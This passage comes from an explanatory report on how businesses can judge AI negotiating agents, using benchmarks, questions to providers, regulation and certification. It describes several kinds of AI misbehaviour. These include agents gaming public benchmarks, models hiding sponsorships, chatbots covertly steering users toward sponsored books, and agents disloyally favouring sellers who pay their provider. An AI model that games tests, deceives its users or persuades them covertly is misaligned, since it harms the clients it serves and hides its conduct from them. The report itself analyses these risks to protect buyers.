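Providers can also choose which ranking to advertise. Zhu and colleagues publish ten, two for each of five groupings of the cases, one with the scaffold and one without. Seven of the 13 models are in the top three of at least one ranking, and four come first in at least one. A provider using ERNIE-4.5 could truthfully advertise "fourth of 13 in hiring negotiations", although the same model with the same scaffold came last on price. A client who sees a rank should check the full results for the ranking based on cases most like her own purchases.

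### Contamination and training to the test

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes material from the test. On a mathematics benchmark, the model may remember the answers. A negotiation has no answer to memorise because the result also depends on the counterpart. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes PieArena harder to game.

A model could still exploit what it has learned about these benchmarks. PieArena's cases have fixed private limits, and its code and data are public. A model that learned the contractor's lowest acceptable price during training could hold out for almost the whole surplus. TERMS-Bench prevents this by drawing new limits for every negotiation, but a model could still learn how the program behaves. For example, the counterpart never walks away in the early rounds, so an agent that knew this could open with an extreme offer without losing the deal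 at once, whereas a real dealer might hang up.

A developer can also train a model deliberately to raise its score. Whether this helps the client depends on what the score rewards, as a third benchmark, AgoraBench, illustrates. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, built it around nine market settings, including monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. Their score for buyers is roughly

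1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × discount + 1.10 × match,

where the discount is how far the buyer moves the seller from the opening price towards cost, and the match is how closely the purchase resembles what the buyer wanted. Each part can reach 1, so the maximum is 3.

The researchers chose the weights to fit the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score predicted those judgements with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone. It therefore reflects something people value besides profit, since a client may well prefer the right camera at a higher price to the wrong one at a discount. But an agent that buys exactly the right item at the client's maximum price still scores at least 1.1 out of 3, close to GPT-4o's average of 1.25.

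Oh and colleagues then used this score to guide and train models, which raised the models' deal rates. A client whose instructions already specify the exact machine gains nothing from a better match, and a higher deal rate doesn't necessarily mean better prices, so she should ask for the surplus share separately.

Training an agent on a public simulator may be easy even for a weak provider, so a high score on a public benchmark is a weaker signal of skill than the same score on negotiations the provider has never seen.

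### How quickly scores go out of date

AgoraBench appeared in 2026, but its main results cover GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Gemini 1.5 models, so those results are of little use to anyone choosing an agent today. PieArena's newest models date from late 2025. The newest models in the published TERMS-Bench results, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from spring 2026.

A newer model does not always bargain as well as the one it replaces. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.660 on TERMS-Bench, below the 0.694 of Claude Opus 4.6, and the difference is larger than the margin of error. GPT-5.2 also ranked below GPT-5 in PieArena, both overall and on price alone. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how well its successor will bargain, even when the successor is better at most other tasks.

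A client can check TERMS-Bench's public leaderboard to see whether anyone has tested the exact model her provider uses. If nobody has, an older score from the same developer is only a starting point. TERMS-Bench is also designed to accept a firm's own product prices, so a provider could run its current agent on a client's catalogue at moderate cost. If competitors agreed to do this, a provider's refusal would be informative.

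### What the scores leave out about loyalty

Neither TERMS-Bench nor PieArena gives the tested agent a reason to favour the other side. The agent has no sponsor or partner dealer, and its developer sells nothing in the negotiation. An agent whose provider takes commissions could therefore earn an excellent score without cheating on the test.

Suppose an agent wins $694 of a $1,000 surplus when it bargains loyally. Its provider earns commissions from a fifth of the dealers, and with those dealers the agent wins only $250, as the skilled but disloyal agent did in the label-printer example. The client's average gain is

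0.8 × $694 + 0.2 × $250 = about $605.

That is what she would expect from a loyal agent with a score of 0.605, around the middle of the TERMS-Bench table, but the disloyal agent would still appear at the top.

PieArena's lie rate measures false statements to the counterpart, not loyalty to the agent's own side. Its reputation score, in which an AI judge rates an agent's suitability for repeat business, is no better as a measure of loyalty. Agents with higher scores tended to win less for their own side.

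The most relevant test in TERMS-Bench varies how openly the counterpart reveals its attitude. All 13 models won less when they received informative messages, even though the information should have helped them. The loss ranged from about $9 to $63 on a $1,000 surplus, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest losses despite leading overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages lead agents to concede too much, which resembles the politeness that training can instil. The loss shrank for all 11 models that the researchers retested with Amazon prices, perhaps because a known market price was a more reliable guide than the counterpart's tone.

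## Asking who else the agent serves

Negotiation benchmarks can't show whether an agent's provider takes money from dealers, but the provider knows. The client should ask the provider in writing and not rely on what the agent says. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, many models hid the sponsorship when they suggested a sponsor's flight. An agent also can't report a payment that nobody has told it about. A written answer gives the client some evidence if it later proves false.

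### Questions for the provider

1. Who pays you apart from me, and how much of your income comes from them?
2. Can sellers pay to appear in the agent's searches, to rank higher or to get a warmer recommendation?
3. Do you also represent sellers that my agent may bargain with?
4. Who can see my instructions, price limits and past purchases, and what else do you use them for?

Commissions will probably be common. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* describes a study in which eight in ten merchants expected to pay commissions on sales made through agents, though none could fully connect visits from AI services to completed purchases. A merchant that can't trace sales to an agent might pay a flat partnership fee instead, which a client who asks only about commissions could miss.

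If an agent's provider has partnerships with other companies, the client needs to ask what the deals involve. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and easyJet are among the companies that signed deals with Meta for the UK launch of its personal agent, Muse, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. A deal like this might only let the agent use a customer's existing account with the company, or it might include payment for sales.

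A provider that represents both sides has a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose the food company and the label-printer dealer use the same service. The provider knows that the company would pay up to $5,000 and that the dealer would accept as little as $4,000, so it could decide who gets the $1,000 in between. If the dealer sells 2,000 printers a year through the service and the company buys one, the provider has a reason to favour the dealer. The client should ask whether the provider keeps the two sides' data apart and whether it will tell her when it is acting for both.

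Her price limit stays sensitive after the deal, because a dealer who learns that she would have paid $5,000 can hold out for more next time. Infobae's *El regulador de datos del Reino Unido advirtió a las empresas* (2026) reports that UK regulators advise people to check whether a provider can use their information to train its AI or to personalise content and advertising. Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse arriva nel Regno Unito, ma le autorità vigilano* reports that Meta does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems and lets users decide whether it can train on them. This addresses how Meta uses the data, but not what retailers pay Meta.

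Vague answers are nearly useless, because a provider could write "we may receive compensation from some partners" whether one dealer pays it or all of them do. The client should ask for the names of the dealers who pay, or at least for the share of deals that involve them.

City News Service's opinion piece *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* suggests asking the assistant for its ranking rules, then rephrasing the request to exclude sponsored items and checking whether the results change. This could reveal bias in the list of products, but it is less useful for detecting bias in how hard an agent bargains.

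### When silence is bad news

The full disclosure principle, under which clients can treat silence as a bad sign, goes back to separate 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose three providers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have equally skilled agents and handle the same number of deals. Ash takes no commissions, Birch takes them from half the dealers and Cedar takes them from every dealer. As in the label-printer example, the client gains $700 when the dealer pays no commission and $250 when it does. Ash's agent is therefore worth $700 per deal, Birch's $475 on average and Cedar's $250.

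If nobody discloses anything, clients can only assume the average, which is $475. Ash can do better by proving that it takes no commissions, and this lowers what clients expect from the two providers that are still silent:

| Providers that have disclosed | What clients expect from a silent one | Who gains by disclosing next |
|---|---|---|
| None | $475 | Ash, worth $700 |
| Ash | $362.50 | Birch, worth $475 |
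| Ash and Birch | $250 | Nobody |

Cedar never discloses anything, but clients can work out that it is the worst of the three. No law has forced anyone to speak.

The argument depends on Ash being able to prove its claim. If nobody can check whether a provider takes commissions, Cedar will also say that it takes none. All three then make the same claim, clients go back to expecting $475, and Ash gets no reward for its loyalty. A client can check some answers more easily than others. Payments from dealers appear in a provider's accounts, where an auditor could find them, but even the provider may not know about a bias from the developer's training.

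Clients also have to notice when a provider discloses nothing. Suppose they see Ash's proof but keep assuming that the other two are worth $475. Cedar then loses nothing by staying silent, Birch gains nothing by disclosing, and a client who pays a silent provider what she thinks it is worth overpays by $112.50 on average. Someone who has never heard of dealer commissions won't notice that a sales page doesn't mention them. Clients may also fail to use good information. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people delegated only 58% of decisions even when they could identify a good AI system every time.

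Asking the provider directly solves part of this problem. A provider can have many innocent reasons for leaving commissions off its website, but fewer for refusing to tell a client who asks. The client can therefore treat a refusal as bad news without guessing what an omission means.

### The sponsored-book experiment

A client might hire an agent that takes commissions and plan to correct for its bias. Three Princeton researchers tested how well people do this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. A random fifth of the books on display were sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

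Participants also reported whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The researchers scored each person by the share of those guesses that were correct, with zero for anyone who had noticed nothing:

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
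| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would give about 20%, so the top positions alone made little difference. Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. A provider whose agent argues for sellers' products could still truthfully answer that sellers can't buy a higher position, which is why the second question to the provider also covers recommendations.

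The rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since the published standard errors suggest the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers ran the groups with and without labels in separate studies about two weeks apart, so some of the difference could come from who took part. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book.

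One reason may be that a label marks only the sponsored book, while much of the persuasion was in how the chatbots described the other books. They described those books briefly and flatly, with added caveats, and participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbots did more of this. The labels didn't change how the chatbots wrote, except that the chatbots occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

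After choosing, participants could give up the book for $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen labels all along. Evidently, some people in that group had not learned everything they wanted to know from the labels.

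People may expect to be more careful than this. In The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*, 58% of 2,000 US adults who shop with AI said they would trust a recommendation less if they learned a brand had paid for it. But the book experiment gave participants little reason to act on such distrust. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average, and participants weren't spending their own money. Someone choosing between a $600 flight and a $1,400 one might pay more attention to the label.

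The result is less discouraging for a client who asks about commissions before signing. The book buyers saw the label while the chatbot was already arguing for the book. A client who learns beforehand that a provider takes commissions can hire a different one instead of having to resist its agent's advice. A label can't help her much once she has handed over the negotiation, because she isn't there to discount what the agent does.

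### What UK regulators expect

Consumers in the UK already have a right to some of these answers. On 9 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses that use AI agents, according to the law firm TLT. Downes explains in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, that a business whose agent compares deals must disclose how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A retailer is responsible for its agent even if another company designed it, and a breach can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

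That guidance mainly concerns agents that businesses use to deal with their customers. When Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) confirmed that the same law applies to personal agents that act for the consumer. Providers must not mislead customers or omit key information, and their terms must not surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. The CMA also accepts the premise of the adverse selection problem, that suppliers "will always have far more information than their customers do".

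The CMA works with the regulators for financial services (the FCA), data protection (the ICO) and communications (Ofcom) in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators want businesses to think about how they disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations. This is close to the first two questions above, but it doesn't prescribe what a disclosure must contain.

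Lewis Silkin also summarises the DRCF's report on consumers and AI, which warns that agents could use personal data to steer people toward worse outcomes. In one survey it cites, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and only 11% trusted it to place an order. Not letting AI place orders protects consumers from unwanted purchases, but a sponsor can do much of its steering during the comparison. In another survey, 60% would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. This should make providers careful about errors that customers notice, but customers usually don't notice steering.

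On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects from companies that launch personal agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The regulators also expect companies to recheck their compliance whenever a product changes (The Legal 500, *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK*, 2026). A client should likewise recheck the provider's answers about who else the agent serves, because an agent that only compared prices when she signed up may later start earning referral fees on loans.

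A refusal can be hard to interpret, as Muse shows. The FCA's head of innovation reported that Meta had declined to test Muse in the regulator's sandbox, a supervised trial, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), which cites WIRED. Under the theory, a refusal to disclose is a bad sign. But such a test normally takes weeks or months to plan, and Meta had told the FCA about the launch only the month before, so it may have refused for lack of time. Meta says it has "engaged constructively" with regulators, and ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) confirms that Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting on data protection.

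Meta also changed its UK terms after talks with the CMA. Media Drum World reports that Meta must now use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. This appears to be a promise of competence. A provider could use skill and care to build an agent that favours its retail partners, so clients shouldn't read the term as a promise of loyalty.

Financial services have stricter rules. The FCA warns that a company may need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or arranges credit, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Regulated companies must avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Detailed rules on data are still to come, and the ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, according to Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*.

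The owner of the food company would get little help from most of this, because she is buying for a business and consumer law protects people who buy for themselves. She has to get her answers through the contract.

### Rules in the EU and the US

The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices requires businesses that show consumers search results to clearly disclose paid advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. This rule should cover a list of printers in which dealers had bought the top places. It is less clear whether the rule covers a dealer who pays an agent's provider to make the agent bargain less hard. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, but it contains no general duty to disclose who else pays for the AI.

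US federal law bans deceptive business practices, but it is unsettled how the ban applies to an agent with a conflict of interest. An article in the National Law Review gives the hypothetical example of a consumer who asks an agent for the best mortgage. The agent applies for a more expensive loan because the platform earns money by sending customers to that lender. The article leaves open whether the application binds the consumer, and whether the platform or the lender is responsible. It also describes proposals discussed by the law professor Mark Bartholomew, including protections against self-dealing and "algorithmic nutrition labels". The book experiment suggests that such labels would be more useful to someone choosing an agent than to someone already taking its advice.

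### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Disclosure leaves the client to protect herself. A duty of loyalty would instead require the provider to put her interests ahead of its own, as a lawyer must for a client.

In *AI Loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers treat loyalty as a design goal alongside values such as fairness and privacy. They call a system loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, discloses them and puts its users' interests first. Under this definition, disclosing a commission is not enough if the provider could have avoided taking it. They also expect loyal systems to have a competitive advantage, but this would depend on clients being able to recognise them.

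Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) approaches the question through the law and economics of human agents, where loyalty is a long-standing problem. The Loyal Agents project, run by Stanford University and the US organisation Consumer Reports, works on how to make agents loyal to consumers, both technically and legally. In the UK, the CMA is unlikely to introduce a new duty soon, since it does not currently favour sweeping new rules, according to the law firm Bristows.

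The main objection is that a duty has little effect if nobody can detect a breach. Kolt himself doubts that the usual monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. In the label-printer example, the skilled but disloyal agent cost the owner $450. To prove that loss, she would have to show that the dealer would have accepted less, and the dealer has no reason to help her.

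Suppose again that the dealer passes $150 of this to the provider, and that a provider that is caught only has to repay the client's $450. Disloyalty is then unprofitable only if the chance of being caught is at least

150 ÷ 450 = one third.

If the chance is 1%, the provider expects to lose $4.50 and gain $150. The penalty would have to be $15,000 per deal to deter it.

One reply is that a court doesn't need to know the dealer's lowest price. Under the traditional law of agency, an agent that takes a secret commission generally has to hand it over even if the client can't prove a loss. The owner would then need evidence only of the $150 commission, which is in the accounts of two companies. Handing over the $150 wouldn't deter providers much by itself, because the provider would lose only what it had gained, so the law would need to add a fine or a refund of fees.

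Some breaches are also easier to expose when the agent is software than when it is human. A provider that puts a biased sentence in its prompt repeats it in every negotiation. Over 10,000 such deals, the provider would collect $1.5 million and its clients would lose $4.5 million, and a single leaked prompt could reveal the whole scheme. A regulator with the power to demand prompts and payment records wouldn't have to reconstruct any individual negotiation. Nobody knows how often such a scheme would be discovered, but the relevant chance is the chance of discovering the whole scheme, which could be much higher than the chance of catching one bad deal.

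These replies work for commissions and biased prompts, but they are much weaker when the bias exists only in the model's parameters, where there may be no payment to trace or biased instruction to leak. It is unclear who would be in breach if a model had learned to favour its developer's products without anyone intending it. And if an agent concedes too early because training made it polite, the provider has no conflict of interest, so a duty of reasonable care would fit the failure better than a duty of loyalty.

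## Checking certificates and audits

A client who doubts a provider's answers can ask whether anyone independent has checked them. Some providers will respond with a certificate. To judge it, the client needs to know what the certifier tested and on which version of the agent, who did the testing, who paid for it, and what the certifier loses if the certificate is wrong.

### What a certificate is worth

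Suppose 40 of 100 providers are good, and a certifier approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The certificate then goes to 36 good providers and 18 bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a certified provider is good is

(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 36 ÷ 54 = two thirds.

Of the 46 providers without a certificate, only 4 are good, or about 9%.

In the earlier example, a skilled agent was worth $100 per deal and a weak one $20. If "good" means skilled, a client should pay up to $73 for a certified agent and $27 for an uncertified one, compared with $52 if nobody had a certificate. A skilled agent cost $55 to supply, so skilled providers would leave the market at $52 but might stay if they could get this certificate.

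The calculation depends on how much more often the certifier approves good providers than bad ones. If it approved 60% of the bad ones, only half of the certified providers would be good. If it approved both kinds equally often, the certificate would be useless for telling them apart, however demanding the test was.

The client also has to decide what she means by "good". Suppose the certifier tests data security, and loyal and disloyal providers are equally likely to pass. The certificate may be excellent evidence of security, but it does not change the chance that the provider is loyal.

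### Why a certifier may reveal little

Providers usually pay for their own certificates. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied what a certifier would choose to reveal about sellers who know their own quality. In some theoretical markets, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the surplus.

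The three providers from the disclosure example show how this can happen. Ash's agent is worth $700 per deal to a client, Birch's $475 and Cedar's $250. Suppose clients pay what they expect an agent to be worth, assume the worst of anyone without a certificate, and can't check anything themselves. The certifier charges every provider the same fee per deal:

| What the certifier does | Best fee | Who pays | Income from one deal each |
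|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | $225 | All three | $675 |
| Approves everyone but Cedar | $337.50 | Ash and Birch | $675 |
| Publishes each agent's exact value | $225 | Ash and Birch | $450 |

A certifier that approves everyone gives clients no information, but all three providers still pay for a certificate because clients would assume that a provider without one is as bad as Cedar. The certifier earns less if it publishes exact values, because Cedar then has no reason to pay and the certifier can't raise its fee without losing Birch.

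Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, Ash gains little from a certificate that Cedar also holds, so Ash would pay a rival certifier to prove that its agent is worth $700.

But competition can also reward leniency if providers can choose their certifier and hide their failures. Suppose each provider applies to three certifiers like the one in the Bayes example, whose mistakes are independent, and shows clients any approval it gets. A bad provider's chance of at least one approval rises from 30% to

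1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

Bad providers can get certified by trying one auditor after another until one passes them. Almost every good provider is certified too, so only about half of certified providers are now good, even though no certifier has lowered its standards. A client should therefore ask whether a provider has failed an audit or recently changed auditors.

There is some evidence that credit rating agencies are more lenient when they stand to earn more from the companies they rate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

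Even an honest certifier may publish less than it knows. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers with pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The provider may have the full report, so a client should ask for it. If the provider won't share it, the client can't tell whether the agent barely passed or passed easily.

### Web trust seals

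*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether website seals helped people find trustworthy sites. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own assessments of their practices. BBBOnLine charged a similar amount but evaluated applicants in more detail.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and tested them. It gave each sign-up form a different email address, then counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. The study covered about half a million of the most popular sites:

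| Seal | Number of sites | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 94.6% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 97.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 99.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 97.5% |

About 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A rational visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. TRUSTe's sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which he did because complex sites might both seek seals more often and fail more tests. BBBOnLine's better result is much less certain, because it is based on only three untrustworthy sites and is not statistically significant.

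TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor measured somewhat different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but SiteAdvisor would mark it down. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that SiteAdvisor's tests were closer to what users cared about. If so, a TRUSTe seal could mislead users even when the site followed TRUSTe's rules.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to make changes first. But a failure rate doesn't show whether the applicants who failed were the bad ones. If a certifier in the Bayes example rejected 12 of the 100 providers, all of them bad, it would still approve 48 bad providers along with the 40 good ones, so only 45% of certified providers would be good.

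TRUSTe also lost little when it was wrong. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything. Its terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates.

As TRUSTe grew, the share of its certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no tests from the earlier years, so he judged every site by its later behaviour. He suggests that users learn slowly, which lets bad sites profit from a reputation that earlier, better ones built. Early customers of a new AI certificate may also be better than later ones, so a client shouldn't judge the certificate only by the famous companies that got it first.

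BBBOnLine checked applicants more strictly, but it listed only 631 certificates, had a backlog and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants. A good AI provider may likewise lack a demanding certificate only because the certifier hasn't assessed it yet.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly report from an auditor that they choose and pay. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their licences every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their licences for false reports. Yet plants and auditors told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

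The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, they changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

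Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. Repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

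Across all pollutants, auditors in the existing system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, about 66% of their "within the limit" reports were correct under the existing system and 92% under the reforms.

Some firms audited plants in both groups, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system. Honest auditors joining the new system therefore can't fully explain the difference. The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations in response.

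Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing who chose and paid the auditor from the effect of the repeat measurements. They also caution that the results may not apply in other industries. But the experiment gives a client good reason to care less about an auditor's name and more about who hired it and whether anyone repeats its tests. She should be suspicious of an audit that costs less than the testing would, or of scores that cluster just above the pass mark.

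Clients could copy part of the Gujarat reform by hiring the auditor themselves, so that the auditor wouldn't depend on the provider for its next contract. A $40,000 test is too expensive for one small firm, but 100 firms could share it for $400 each.

### The AIUC-1 certificate

The main certificate designed for AI agents is AIUC-1, which a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. An auditor reviews the provider's code, settings and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. The certificate lasts twelve months, with new technical tests at least every three months.

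AIUC-1 is still new. Schellman (2026), a compliance firm, announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that completed its accreditation in November, describes itself as one of only a few authorised auditors. The British standards body BSI also offers the audit of a company's policies and controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). In October, the US accountants' professional body, the AICPA, announced a joint certification with AIUC to review the business risks of AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The financial software company BlackLine announced its AIUC-1 certificate on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

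*What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists the controls that AIUC-1 covers. Several would matter to the owner of the food company. The provider must have safeguards against leaks of confidential information, which could include her price limit, and against unauthorized actions by the agent, such as an unapproved payment. It must also keep logs and have a plan for false outputs that cause customers large financial losses.

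But nothing on the list covers how much of the surplus an agent wins or whether sellers pay the provider. The provider has to check its model's developer for data handling, security and compliance, but not whether the model is biased toward the developer's own products. The tests for deceptive outputs could catch an agent that hides a sponsorship, but only if a tester gave it a sponsor to hide.

The security executive Lenny Zeltser describes further limits in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the provider decides which of its agents to certify and with which tools and data. A client should therefore check that the report names the agent, tools and model version she will get. She should also ask for the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Otherwise, if the provider changed its model the day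 after a test, the new model might go untested for three months.

Providers choose and pay their AIUC-1 auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. UiPath, an automation company with an AIUC-1 certificate, helped develop the standard. This is common for industry standards and doesn't mean the company's results are wrong, but it is another reason to read the full report.

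AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This differs from TRUSTe, which disclaimed responsibility. The incentive works best for obvious failures such as a data leak, because a client who doesn't notice that she overpaid won't make a claim, and AIUC won't lose anything.

### Management standards and government schemes

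ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how the organisation reviews them. Its certifiers face more outside scrutiny than AIUC does, because accreditation bodies assess them. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for these certifiers. But a well-managed company can still take commissions or sell an agent that negotiates poorly.

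The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance. Zeltser points out that it offers no direct route to certification, so a provider that claims to be "NIST certified" on this basis is claiming a certification that doesn't exist. NIST has also begun work on standards for AI agents, focusing on security and on letting agents from different companies work together.

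| Scheme | Security | Management process | Bargaining skill | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Tests it | Audits some of it | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only through management | Audits it | No | No |
| NIST's framework and agent work | Guidance | Guidance | No | No |

State legislation focuses more on who does the auditing and on the safety of AI systems. California's AB 1405 provides for a public registry of AI auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety measures. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028, which is too late to help anyone choosing an agent now. None of the three was designed to test an agent's bargaining skill or to find out whether sellers pay its provider.

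A registry would help a client check that an auditor exists and has no record of misconduct. It wouldn't necessarily make the auditor's reports reliable. Gujarat's auditors filed unreliable reports even though the regulator could revoke their licences.

A client who wants independent evidence about commissions could ask for an accountant's report on the provider's income from sellers. This would address her question about loyalty more directly than any certificate in the table, though it would not cover biases that come from training.

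### Test results that others can repeat

Mittal proposes a form of attestation that depends less on trusting the certifier. An independent tester runs a public benchmark on the agent and publishes a signed transcript. The transcript includes the random seed, a number that lets anyone who doubts the result rerun the test under the same conditions.

The tester also adds each attestation to a public log that nobody can quietly edit. Mittal borrows this idea from Certificate Transparency, which made it possible to detect false certificates issued by web security companies. Each claim about an agent's ability would name the version tested and expire after a set period, such as 30 days, or as soon as the provider changed the model.

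For a negotiating agent, the transcript would contain both sides' price limits, every offer and the final prices. Suppose a tester attests that an agent won 0.694 of the surplus, the top score on TERMS-Bench, and a client repeats 100 of the negotiations. Her score may differ because an AI model's answers vary from run to run. But given the margins of error estimated earlier, a result below about 0.64 would be a good reason to suspect the attestation or the version of the agent she was given.

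Testers could also put up a bond that they forfeit to clients if a repeat test shows that they inflated a score. Suppose a provider offers a tester $5,000 for a false result, and outsiders repeat one test in five, as in Gujarat. If each repeat would expose the fraud, the bond has to be at least

$5,000 ÷ 0.2 = $25,000

to make the bribe unprofitable. At one repeat in a hundred, it has to be $500,000.

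Repeating a test doesn't reveal whether it was a good test. A tester could choose negotiations that suit its customer and still report the results honestly. If the test is public, a provider could also train its agent on it. Keeping the test private would prevent this, but then outsiders couldn't repeat it. One compromise is to publish each set of negotiations only after replacing it with a new one, though by then the agent may have changed too.

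Mittal acknowledges that a colluding provider and tester could still profit until clients had seen enough of their own results to notice, which could take a long time with a negotiating agent. He recommends treating attestation as a way to share the cost of testing, so that a client who stops trusting a tester can go back to testing agents herself.

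## Weighing the developer's reputation

A client who can't afford to test agents may choose one from a famous developer. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) defines an agent's reputation as what buyers believe about its hidden type after seeing its history, which can include past work, reviews, test scores and certificates.

A client can use a developer's good reputation to judge traits that are already fixed, such as how well the agent bargains. That reputation can also give the developer something to lose, and so a reason to keep serving her well after she signs up. Reputation serves these purposes only if bad service becomes known.

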